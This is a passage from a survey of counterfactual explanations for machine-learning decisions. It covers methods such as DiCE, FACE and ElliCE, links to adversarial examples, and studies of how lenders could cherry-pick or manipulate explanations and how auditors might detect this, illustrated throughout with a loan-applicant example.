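The first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter and colleagues' formula. The determinant in the third term measures diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+D)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical. "Income 4, savings 2" and "income 3, savings 4" are 3 apart if we add up the differences in income and savings, so the determinant is 0.94. If the second counterfactual is "income 3.9, savings 2.2" instead, the determinant is only 0.41.

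DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the desired output. If a model approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, a squared penalty with a target of 100% keeps pushing the estimate up after it has passed 50%, which requires needlessly large changes. DiCE's penalty drops to zero once the estimate clears the threshold by a fixed margin.

On four datasets about income, credit and bail, Mothilal and colleagues found that nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even when they asked for ten. As they asked for more, methods without a diversity term returned more duplicates or failures. DiCE's results were up to eleven times as diverse, but they were further from the original inputs. Validity was lower on the harder hospital admissions data, where Mothilal, Tan and colleagues found that between 68% and 99% of counterfactuals were valid across five settings.

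A varied list of counterfactuals can still be bad advice. For a single 22-year-old woman in the income data with a high school education and a service job, DiCE generated a counterfactual in which the model predicted an income above $50,000 if she were a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues let users fix some features or limit their range, but someone has to set these constraints for each person. DiCE remains a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition.

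### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, searched only among changes that are open to the person. If $A(x)$ is the set of those changes, they look for

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

where +1 is the desired decision. Some features, such as age, are fixed. Others can change in one direction only, since people can get a PhD but can't give it back. Others come in whole numbers, so nobody can go from five credit cards to half a card. Costs depend on how a person would rank in the population before and after the change. In one version, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

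Because the model is linear and the possible changes form a finite grid, standard software can find the smallest one that would change the decision or prove that none exists. Suppose our applicant could raise her income to at most 3.5 and her savings to at most 2.5. Her best possible score would be 9.5, so no change she could make would get her the loan. A method that searches from random starting points might also return nothing, but that wouldn't prove that no such change exists.

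Ustun and colleagues used this to test how ordinary choices in building a model affect people's options. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a setting that makes a model use fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed, but at the strictest setting some people had no way to get approved. For the rest, the median change needed for approval nearly doubled, from a shift of 20 percentiles in some feature to 39. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. They suggested replacing it with whether the customer had defaulted recently.

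In another test, they trained a model on data that included no one under 35. The median young adult then had to move at least 66 percentiles in some feature, compared with 14 when the data included young people.

The proof that no change would get an applicant approved applies only to linear models, and only to the changes listed as possible. A lender that sets very generous limits on those changes can claim that everyone has a way to get approved, although the audit would show that the changes are very difficult for some people. An applicant who follows the advice but also changes something else may still be rejected, because the explanation doesn't mention which features have to stay the same.

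### Staying near real cases

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, worried about advice that is numerically close to a person's current situation but unrealistic, such as telling someone with a severe disability to do more sport to get life insurance. They also thought a realistic goal wasn't enough if the person had no feasible way to reach it. A low-skilled worker who needs to double their salary, for example, may be unable to do so without first learning new skills.

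FACE therefore looks for a route through real cases. It treats each person in the data as a point and links points that are close together. Each link's weight is its length times −log of the density of cases at its midpoint, so links across empty regions have a higher weight. FACE then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a real case that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

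For example, an applicant might reach approval in a single step of length 2 across a region with a density of 0.01, which has a weight of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. Three steps of length 1 through a region with a density of 0.2 have a total weight of only 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so FACE would choose this longer path. Users can also delete links, such as any that require a divorce. On images of handwritten digits, FACE turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of zeros that looked increasingly like an 8.

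*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE and scores a path by the density along its whole length, which practical versions of FACE approximate with the density at the midpoint.

A dense path doesn't prove that a person could follow it, because the data usually record many people at one moment rather than the same people over time. Applicants may form a chain, each a little richer than the last, without anyone having moved along it. The density requirement can also exclude the people who most need advice. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that if FACE links only very close cases, people in sparse regions, such as members of underrepresented groups, have no links. It suggests allowing longer steps if the density along them is high enough, either at every point or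 on average.

Plausibility is harder to achieve for images, because almost no combination of pixel values looks like a photograph. Many methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. In their 2023 review, Laugel and colleagues describe methods that run each candidate through such a network and penalise those it can't reproduce accurately, because a poor reproduction suggests that the candidate doesn't resemble the training data.

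### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for the closest input that changes a decision is also a way to fool a classifier. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often by a change that people can't see. Wachter and colleagues noticed that one well-known method for attacking image classifiers finds the smallest change that alters the label, and they described the result as a counterfactual under another name. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and proves limits on how far apart their answers can be.

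Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates both concepts with a bank loan application. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer existing loan. In the adversarial example, she claims to have two more pets than she does, which works because the model happens to respond to pets and the bank won't check.

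Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples in two ways. First, the model has to be wrong about an adversarial example, but it may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. For example, scattering dots around a handwritten 0 can make a classifier misread it as a 5, though it is still clearly a 0. If one redraws the lower left of a 6 until it becomes a 5, the classifier is right to change its answer. Second, a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only needs to be close enough to work.

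Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, differing only in what the altered features mean to people. Loan applicants understand what a change to their salary or existing loans means, but not a change to the brightness of a single pixel. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

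These two accounts can conflict. "Two more pets" is meaningful, so on Browne and Swift's account it could be an explanation, but for Freiesleben it is an adversarial example if extra pets don't make anyone more creditworthy. It is also a true counterfactual about the model. The applicant can't use it honestly, but the bank's engineers would want to know about it, and a method that returns only plausible and sensible changes might never show them the problem. On one theory that Freiesleben mentions, adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the label in the training data but that people don't notice. If so, they may reveal more about how the model works than an explanation that looks natural.

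Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations are built for different purposes. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), attackers often want a change that people can't see and that makes the model confidently wrong, and they rarely care whether the altered input is realistic or whether anyone could achieve it in practice.

### Explanations that rest on no real case

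A classifier gives an answer for every input, even those unlike anything in its training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) worried that some counterfactuals rely on the model's answers to such unfamiliar inputs. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model makes the same decision at every point on the path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired answer but there are no correctly classified training cases.

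The search for pockets began by finding, for each test case, the nearest correctly classified training case with the other label. It then generated many random inputs within that distance of the test case and checked which of those with the other label connected to a training case.

| Data and model | Test cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
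|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

On a fourth dataset, of iris flowers, 41% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Three existing explanation methods were then tested on the cases where more than a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of their explanations were justified. The worst results were on the iris data, while on the recidivism data all three methods reached at least 94%. Unjustified counterfactuals are therefore common, but the methods mostly avoided them, even where a random choice would often have picked one.

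An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, so an applicant who reached one of these pockets would get the loan from the same lender. But the approval would have no basis in anyone's repayment record. Poyiadzi and colleagues make the related point that a person who follows advice into a region where the model is unreliable may get a loan and then default on it. Laugel and colleagues argue that giving a doctor an explanation based on no existing medical case could be dangerous.

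A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. The lender's approved region is everything on one side of a straight line, so every point in it connects to every other. If the lender has ever correctly approved anyone, an income of 6 with savings of −2 is justified. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples tend to be justified, so the test may not rule those out either.

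### Requirements that conflict

No explanation can be best in every respect. The closest counterfactual for our applicant by straight-line distance is an income of 3.8 with savings of 2.4, but the sparsest ones change only income or only savings. A diverse set must include some more distant inputs. The closest input is also on the boundary, where a small change to the model could make it invalid, and few real cases may be near it.

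*Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares DiCE, FACE and its own method, StEP, which takes a series of small steps. These are its results for a logistic regression model of credit card default:

| Method | People it found a counterfactual for | Average length of the path |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 35.3 |
| FACE | 54% | 5.6 |
| StEP | 100% | 7.2 |

DiCE succeeded for everyone but often proposed very large changes, sometimes far from any real data. FACE's paths were short on average, but that average excludes almost half of the people, for whom it found no path and who may have been the hardest to help. StEP did well on both measures in this comparison, so some methods handle the trade-off much better than others.

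Most methods handle conflicts between requirements either by adding them together with weights or by ranking them by priority. In their 2023 review, Laugel and colleagues complain that researchers carefully defend their choice of requirements but rarely defend how they combine them. To show that this matters, they generated counterfactuals for the same case in five ways: maximising closeness alone, density alone, a weighted sum of the two, closeness with a minimum density, and density within a maximum distance. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered widely across the data. A weighted sum may also satisfy each requirement only partly, and a user cannot tell which one was sacrificed for the other.

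The review recommends giving people several explanations with different trade-offs. This avoids imposing one answer, but somebody still has to decide which ones to show.

### What no method can guarantee

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied a different kind of conflict. They consider methods that explain a decision by listing one or more sets of feature values, and they state nine axioms that such a method might satisfy:

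| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every decision gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly these values in the case, with any others, always changes the decision |
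| Novelty | An explanation contains no value that the case has |
| Strong Validity | No case with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the case changes its decision |

They proved that no method can satisfy all the axioms in any of these seven sets for every possible classifier:

1. Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
2. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
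3. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
4. Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
5. Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
6. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
7. Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these follow directly from the definitions. If an explanation contains only values the case already has, putting them into the case can't change the decision, which gives the fifth set. For the third, suppose a lender approves people who have either a guarantor or a co-applicant, but not both. An applicant with neither would get the loan by finding a guarantor. But no new value rules out a refusal in every case, because the lender refuses people who have both a guarantor and a co-applicant.

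All seven sets must include Success, because a method that never returns an explanation can't violate any of the other eight axioms. The theorem is therefore about what a method must give up to always return an explanation.

Amgoud and Cooper also proved that certain combinations of axioms pick out five families of explanation. Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

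| Family | Axioms that define it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reasons | Coreness, Non-Triviality | Why the beach? The day is hot, as on every trip to the beach |
| Local necessary reasons | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Why the mountain, for a climber on a mild day? The day is mild, and any other temperature would change the decision |
| Global sufficient reasons | Strong Validity | What rules out the mountain? Liking reading, whatever the temperature |
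| Sceptical sufficient reasons | Novelty, Strong Validity | What would have avoided the cinema, for a reader on a freezing day? A hot day, which always rules out the cinema |
| Credulous sufficient reasons | Novelty, Weak Validity | What else would have avoided the cinema for that reader? Liking skiing, though skiers still go to the cinema on mild days |

Nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, give credulous sufficient reasons, such as "an income of 4". That income would have got our applicant the loan, but someone with savings of 1 would need an income of 4.5. Proximity, sparsity and plausibility are ways to choose among reasons of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover conflicts between them. A single run of the model can check that such a reason works, but checking that no closer one exists is co-NP-complete even for models that are simple logical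 formulas, which means that computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, would suit people better because they are shorter and there are fewer of them. But they won't often exist for an applicant like ours. A feature's value is a necessary reason only if replacing it with any other value would change the decision. Her income of 3 isn't a necessary reason for the refusal, because she would still be refused with an income of 2. The same is true of her savings. The definition works best for features like the weather, where no value is more or less favourable than another.

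Credulous sufficient reasons always exist, as long as the model gives more than one decision. But Amgoud and Cooper point out that they may not exist once a method excludes changes a person can't make. Such a method must sometimes return no explanation. If it can also prove that none exists, as Ustun and colleagues' method can for linear models, the applicant at least learns that nothing she could have done would have changed the decision.

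## Many true counterfactuals for one decision, and who chooses among them

Our applicant would have got the loan with an income of 4, with savings of 4, or with any other combination that scores at least 10. All of these statements are true of the lender's formula, but the lender will probably give her only one or two, and the formula doesn't determine which.

Let $V$ be the set of inputs that a model approves. Every member of $V$ supplies a true counterfactual explanation for anyone the model refuses. Somebody has to rank the members of $V$ to choose which explanation to give. The model determines which inputs belong to $V$ but doesn't rank them, so two lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different true explanations.

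Counterfactual explanations of the same decision can differ without conflicting. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, point out that each of them is correct but may be of no use to the person who gets it. Checking the explanations more carefully therefore wouldn't make them more useful. This differs from what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where rival theories fit all the data equally well but usually conflict, so at least one of them is wrong.

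Even if only the closest member of $V$ counts as an explanation, which member is closest depends on the distance measure. In the law-school example, one measure led to advice about grades and another to advice about the exam. The result also depends on the choice of search algorithm and on which of several equally accurate models the lender adopted.

### The algorithm and the random seed

Brughmans and colleagues measured how much the choice of algorithm matters. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 decisions by each model with ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP, and Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that keep the decision the same whatever else changes. This produced 192,000 explanations.

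One of the cases was a 26-year-old widow with a local government job, whom the model predicted to earn less than $50,000 a year. Nine of the ten counterfactual algorithms found an answer. Two of them changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. Another raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. Four changed her race. One changed her to a 39-year-old man with a master's degree, whose marital status was "never married" and whose family relationship was "wife". For any one of the 14 features, someone could choose an answer that left it unchanged, and for any one except capital losses, they could choose an answer that changed it.

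To summarise all the cases, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of features that at least one of the ten explanations left out, and the share that at least one contained:

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Features a provider could leave out | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Features a provider could include | 62.1% | 63.3% |

The first row is a little less alarming than it looks, because a feature counts as avoidable unless all ten explanations contain it, and many explanations are short. In the random forest tests, one algorithm changed only about 16% of the features, so it alone made the other 84% avoidable. The average also includes features that the model hardly uses, which nobody would need to hide. But the figure is so close to 100% that important features must usually have been avoidable too. With 20 features, it implies that roughly one decision in twelve has a feature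 that appears in all ten explanations.

The share of features that a provider could include ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets. It was higher for algorithms that aim for plausible results, mainly because they change more features at once. The type of model made almost no difference.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, give another example, a person refused credit in an Australian dataset with 14 features. They mention ten algorithms and list nine, one of which found no counterfactual. These are the other eight:

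| Algorithm | Features changed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE (for sparsity) | 4 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (for proximity) | 5 | The same four, and age |
| NICE (for plausibility) | 7 | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
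| NICE (nearest real case) | 8 | The same seven, and job status |
| WIT | 14 | All of them |

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. This is true, but four of the features, including sex, appear only in WIT's answer, which changes all 14. Someone told they needed to differ in 14 respects would probably ask for another explanation. A provider would more realistically be tempted to choose between short answers such as SEDC's and DiCE's, which each change one feature, but not the same one.

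Even one algorithm can give several counterfactuals for the same decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a version of DiCE that picks features at random and replaces them with values from other people in the data. It starts by changing one feature, tries more if that fails, and returns the first combination that changes the decision. Its random choices depend on a starting number called the seed, so a provider who dislikes one counterfactual can change the seed and run the algorithm again.

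### Equally accurate models

A lender who trains a model on past loans could usually have trained a different one that fits the data just as well. A counterfactual that is true of one model may be false of the other. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious which counterfactuals to give in this situation.

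This is a lesser problem than the others in one way, because the lender used one particular formula to refuse our applicant, and a counterfactual about that formula stays true whatever other formulas might have done. But she wants to know what to do before she applies again, and the counterfactual may not hold if the lender has retrained its model by then.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for counterfactuals that hold for every model of nearly the best accuracy. They call this collection of models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a death. If $\theta$ stands for a model's coefficients, $\hat\theta$ for those of the best model, and $L$ for the error on the training data, the set is

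$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\theta : L(\theta) \leq L(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error one is willing to tolerate. The exact set is usually too complicated to work with, so they approximate it by an ellipsoid around the best model. An altered input $x'$ then passes the threshold $t$ for every model in the ellipsoid if and only if

$$\hat\theta^\top x' - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x'^\top H^{-1} x'} \;\geq\; t$$

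The first term is the score from the best model. The second is a safety margin, in which the matrix $H$ measures how fast the error grows as the coefficients move away from their best values. If the error grows slowly, many different models are almost as good as the best one, and the margin has to be larger.

Suppose the lender's coefficients of 2 and 1 are the most accurate, and any pair within a distance of 0.1 from them is nearly as accurate. The margin is then 0.1 times the square root of income² + savings². Our applicant's usual counterfactual, an income of 4 with savings of 2, scores 10 with the lender's formula but only 9.55 with the least favourable alternative, which is about 1.911 × income + 0.955 × savings. To score at least 10 with every formula in the set while her savings stay at 2, she needs an income of about 4.24. If the coefficients could be up to 0.2 away, she would need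 about 4.5.

She therefore needs at least £2,000 a year more to get the guarantee than she would under the usual answer. Turbal and colleagues prove that for linear models, except in trivial cases, allowing for a wider set of models always makes the closest safe counterfactual more distant. They also tested ElliCE against other methods designed to cope with changes to the model. For neural networks on a diabetes dataset, they counted how many counterfactuals held for every network in each of two collections. They produced one collection by retraining with different seeds and the other by making small adverse changes to the network's weights.

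| Method | Held for all retrained networks | Average distance | Held for all altered networks | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| T:Rex | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 |
| ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |
| PROPLACE | 48% | 2.01 | 8% | 2.01 |

The two methods with the shortest distances were also the least reliable, but ElliCE had shorter distances than T:Rex and was more reliable, so some methods produce counterfactuals farther from the original input than they need to be. ElliCE's guarantee covers only the ellipsoid, not the true set of accurate models. It is even narrower for neural networks, because Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer.

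They add that, for linear models, ElliCE has only one solution for each applicant, and they see this as resolving the problem of multiple explanations, at least for straight-line distance. But a unique solution is easy to get once somebody has chosen a distance. Even without any allowance for other models, our applicant already had a unique closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, an income of 3.8 with savings of 2.4. The lender still has to choose the distance and the value of $\varepsilon$.

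Advice can also go out of date because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) argues that when many applicants act on their recommendations, they can change the data enough that a refitted model no longer approves them. For example, if hundreds of applicants opened savings accounts because the lender told them to, savings might stop being a good sign of who repays. ElliCE's guarantee doesn't cover this, since it applies to models that fit the original data.

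### Choosing an explanation in order to mislead

Engineers who are debugging their own model want to see as many counterfactuals as possible. Having many becomes a problem when one party chooses the explanation and another party, with different interests, has to accept it. Brughmans et al. and Goethals et al. both distinguish between these cooperative and adversarial settings, and both give a refused loan as an example of the second.

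Goethals and colleagues list three motives for being selective about which explanation to give: avoiding liability, promoting one's beliefs and making money. A rejected job applicant might be told that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and be shown an advert for a Python course. Our lender could also discourage applicants it doesn't want by telling them they needed £20,000 more in savings, while telling those it likes that they needed £10,000 more income. It would apply the same formula to everyone and every explanation would be true, but the applicants it likes would get better advice.

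Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards feasible and actionable explanations invites abuse of this kind, and that this undermines the ethical case for such explanations. The name recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the one with a significant result. Actionability is a particularly convenient excuse because a lender can say it left race and gender out of an explanation because nobody can be expected to change them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh prefer explanations that aim at understanding. That would remove the excuse, but an applicant who understands the decision may still want to know how to get the loan, and the lender would still have to choose which explanation best conveys understanding.

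Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking exactly. A provider has a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$, and a criterion $u$ that scores how good an explanation is. Each random seed counts as a separate method. The explanations available for a case $x$ are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ finds for model $f$. The criterion, together with a fixed rule for breaking ties, puts these in order. A provider who gives any explanation other than the first has cherry-picked.

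In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Its methods find five counterfactuals:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
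| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The lender's real criterion is to change as few features as possible. This selects the first counterfactual, which would alert the woman that her gender mattered. To avoid this, the lender looks at the list and then announces a different criterion, straight-line distance with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third counterfactual now has the shortest distance, 1.025 against 1.044. The lender tells the woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older.

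Researchers commonly use both criteria, and the third counterfactual is the best by the criterion the lender announced. Hinns and colleagues call this trick omittance, because the lender leaves out the criterion it started with. The rescaling also helps, because changing gender or job type always adds a full unit, while €1,000 of income adds only a tenth of one. The ranking therefore favours small changes to numbers over any second change of category.

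The definition assumes that the criterion is sound and that the provider fixed it beforehand, but it doesn't address whether the criterion is fair, a gap that Hinns and colleagues partly acknowledge. A lender that openly adopted the rule "never mention gender" before seeing any applications would not be cherry-picking, but the woman would be no better informed. This might be the more common case in practice, since such a rule is easy to defend as a way of giving only useful advice.

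### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then asked whether an outside auditor could catch a provider who cherry-picks. They considered three levels of access.

An auditor with full access has the provider's code, models, seeds and announced criterion, and can rerun everything. In one test, a provider used ten seeds of the random version of DiCE to explain a random forest's predictions of people's incomes, and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could detect the deception from the first ten cases, because some of the explanations were not the closest available. When it claimed to change as few features as possible, the first ten cases showed no sign of deception, but in eight of the first 100 the provider had passed over a better explanation.

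The difference is that counting features produces many ties, and a provider can break a tie in its own favour without leaving a trace. A larger audit helps a good deal. If 8% of cases expose the provider, an auditor who checks ten random cases will miss them all about 43% of the time, but one who checks 50 will do so less than 2% of the time. No audit of this kind, however large, can show that the provider announced its original criterion, because another criterion might give the same answers.

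An auditor with only partial access, who lacks the seeds for example, can't reproduce individual explanations and has to judge by averages. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search. They ran each seed twice, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones held fixed, and averaged each of the 200 runs over the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a search over fewer features can by chance find one that changes less.

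Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, and an auditor who could see dozens of runs of each kind would probably notice the difference. But it fairly describes the usual audit, in which the auditor has one set of explanations from the provider and cannot know how many others the provider ran.

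At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the explanations. These can't prove anything unless the provider has claimed to use a simple kind of model, because otherwise any model and any method might have produced them. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear formula based on income and gender. People of one gender learn that they needed to earn more than €50,000, while people of the other learn that they needed to earn €50,000 or less. No such formula can produce both patterns, because extra income either raises everyone's score or lowers everyone's. If applicants pooled their explanations, they would know that the lender's claim was false, though most misleading explanations would be harder to detect.

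### Models trained to look fair

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged and only select among its counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can also be trained so that its counterfactuals mislead. Auditors sometimes compare how much two groups would have to change to be approved, and treat a large difference as a sign of discrimination. Slack and colleagues trained models that passed this test, but when they slightly altered the data of people in the favoured group, the same explanation methods found much smaller changes that would get those people approved. Someone who knew about this could offer that group an easier way to get approved while still passing the audit.

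They demonstrated this with four common methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, on data about credit and crime. All four use a step-by-step search, which can get stuck before it finds the closest counterfactual. A method that always found the closest one would not have this weakness, because a small change to an input can bring it closer to the approved region by at most the size of that change. Such methods exist for linear models, but an exact search may be too slow for large neural networks.

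Slack and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the search's starting point, searching over fewer features, or using a smaller model. Each made manipulation harder in their tests, but the smaller models were noticeably less accurate, and a search over fewer features gives no information about the features it leaves out.

### Ways to limit the choice

Giving people several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, makes it harder to mislead them, but the provider still controls what can appear in the explanations. Goethals and colleagues point out that if a provider using DiCE doesn't let sex and race change, the explanations will never reveal discrimination, however many the provider gives.

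Giving people every explanation would take the choice away from the provider. Brughmans and colleagues object that this may be too much to read, which seems right given that one Lending Club applicant had 15 explanations. Giving them all could also expose the model, because counterfactuals can leak enough information for people to steal or game it (*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, 2021).

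Our lender's formula would be easy to steal. Income 4 with savings 2 and income 3 with savings 4 are both on the decision boundary. A competitor who knew both points, and knew that the formula was linear, could find the whole boundary by drawing a straight line through them. Some researchers have proposed merging many counterfactuals into a summary instead of presenting them separately, but Brughmans and colleagues note that different merging methods might also give conflicting results.

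Another approach is to fix the procedure in advance. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting, and that rules rather than providers determine the seeds. In fields such as banking, they want common standards for methods and criteria. This would have stopped the lender in their example from switching criteria after seeing the list. But a provider can still experiment privately before it declares a procedure, and somebody has to choose the standard. For instance, a rule of changing as few features as possible would leave a tie between income and savings for our applicant, since changing either alone would be enough.

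A public standard makes it harder to cherry-pick explanations but easier to train a model that passes the audit. When they manipulate explanations, Slack and colleagues assume that whoever trains the model knows which explanation method the auditor will use. They think this is often realistic, because auditing agencies tend to publish their tests. An auditor could keep some of the tests secret, but it would then be less accountable itself.

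People could also query the model themselves. This could help them expose cherry-picking because, under Hinns and colleagues' definition, a single better counterfactual is enough to prove it, whereas ruling it out may require checking every counterfactual. The woman in their example could enter an income of €28,000 and see what happened when she switched the gender, but she would first have to suspect gender and then try it with the right income. Unlimited queries would also make the model easier to copy or game than a short list of counterfactuals would.

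Counterfactuals that hold across many models protect people from one kind of arbitrariness, but require them to make larger changes. They don't protect against other kinds of arbitrariness. ElliCE, for example, would work just as well for a lender that had decided never to mention gender.

Brughmans and colleagues think the most workable solution for now is for providers to document how they arrived at their explanations and submit that record to a third party. Goethals and colleagues also want independent audits, and they want governments to consult the people affected before deciding which methods to use. Both proposals depend on providers disclosing what they tried and rejected, and Hinns and colleagues found this the hardest thing to check.

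### Attributions disagree too

Feature attributions are, to a large extent, equally open to choice, so the choice among counterfactuals gives little reason to prefer them. Brughmans and colleagues cite a study by Neely and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on text. The correlation between the methods' rankings of features was only 0.19 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they came across such disagreements in their daily work. The practitioners had no principled way to resolve the disagreements and tended to use whichever method they knew best.

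Brughmans and colleagues suspect that counterfactual methods disagree even more. Krishna and colleagues found complete agreement about which seven features mattered most in tabular data. But agreement on the top seven means little if a dataset has few features, and Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of study are hard to compare.

They have a better argument about concealment. A counterfactual explanation can leave out a feature that a full list of attributions would show, as with the district deduction in the loan example. But a refused applicant typically gets only the few features with the highest scores, so this advantage matters less to them.

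The full list can also mislead. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) concludes that people can manipulate both kinds of explanation to hide a model's undesirable features. With Shapley values, a dishonest lender could do this without retraining the model. If it compared each woman it refused with a baseline applicant who was also a woman, gender would contribute exactly 0 to each refusal, however heavily the formula penalised women.

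## Using counterfactuals to change or contest a decision

Even when a lender can choose among many true counterfactuals, the one it gives may still help the applicant. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people get a better decision next time (recourse) and challenge the one they already had (contestability). If counterfactual explanations do both well, that is a better reason to prefer them than their place on Pearl's ladder.

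### From a number in a file to a change in someone's life

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people tend to make when they treat an explanation as advice:

1. A change in a feature's value corresponds clearly to something a person can do.
2. The training data are enough to show how changes in different features compare.
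3. The advice can ignore the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps, and there are only two possible outcomes.

Their main example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose the lender gives an applicant one point for every £5,000 of income and one for each year in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 12. A man who earns £30,000 and has been in his job for four years scores 10. A counterfactual explanation tells him that he needed an income of £40,000. If he finds a new job at that salary, his years in the job reset to zero and his score drops from 10 to 8. If he stays in his current job and gets a raise to £35,000 after a year, he scores 7 + 5 = 12 and gets the loan without reaching £40,000.

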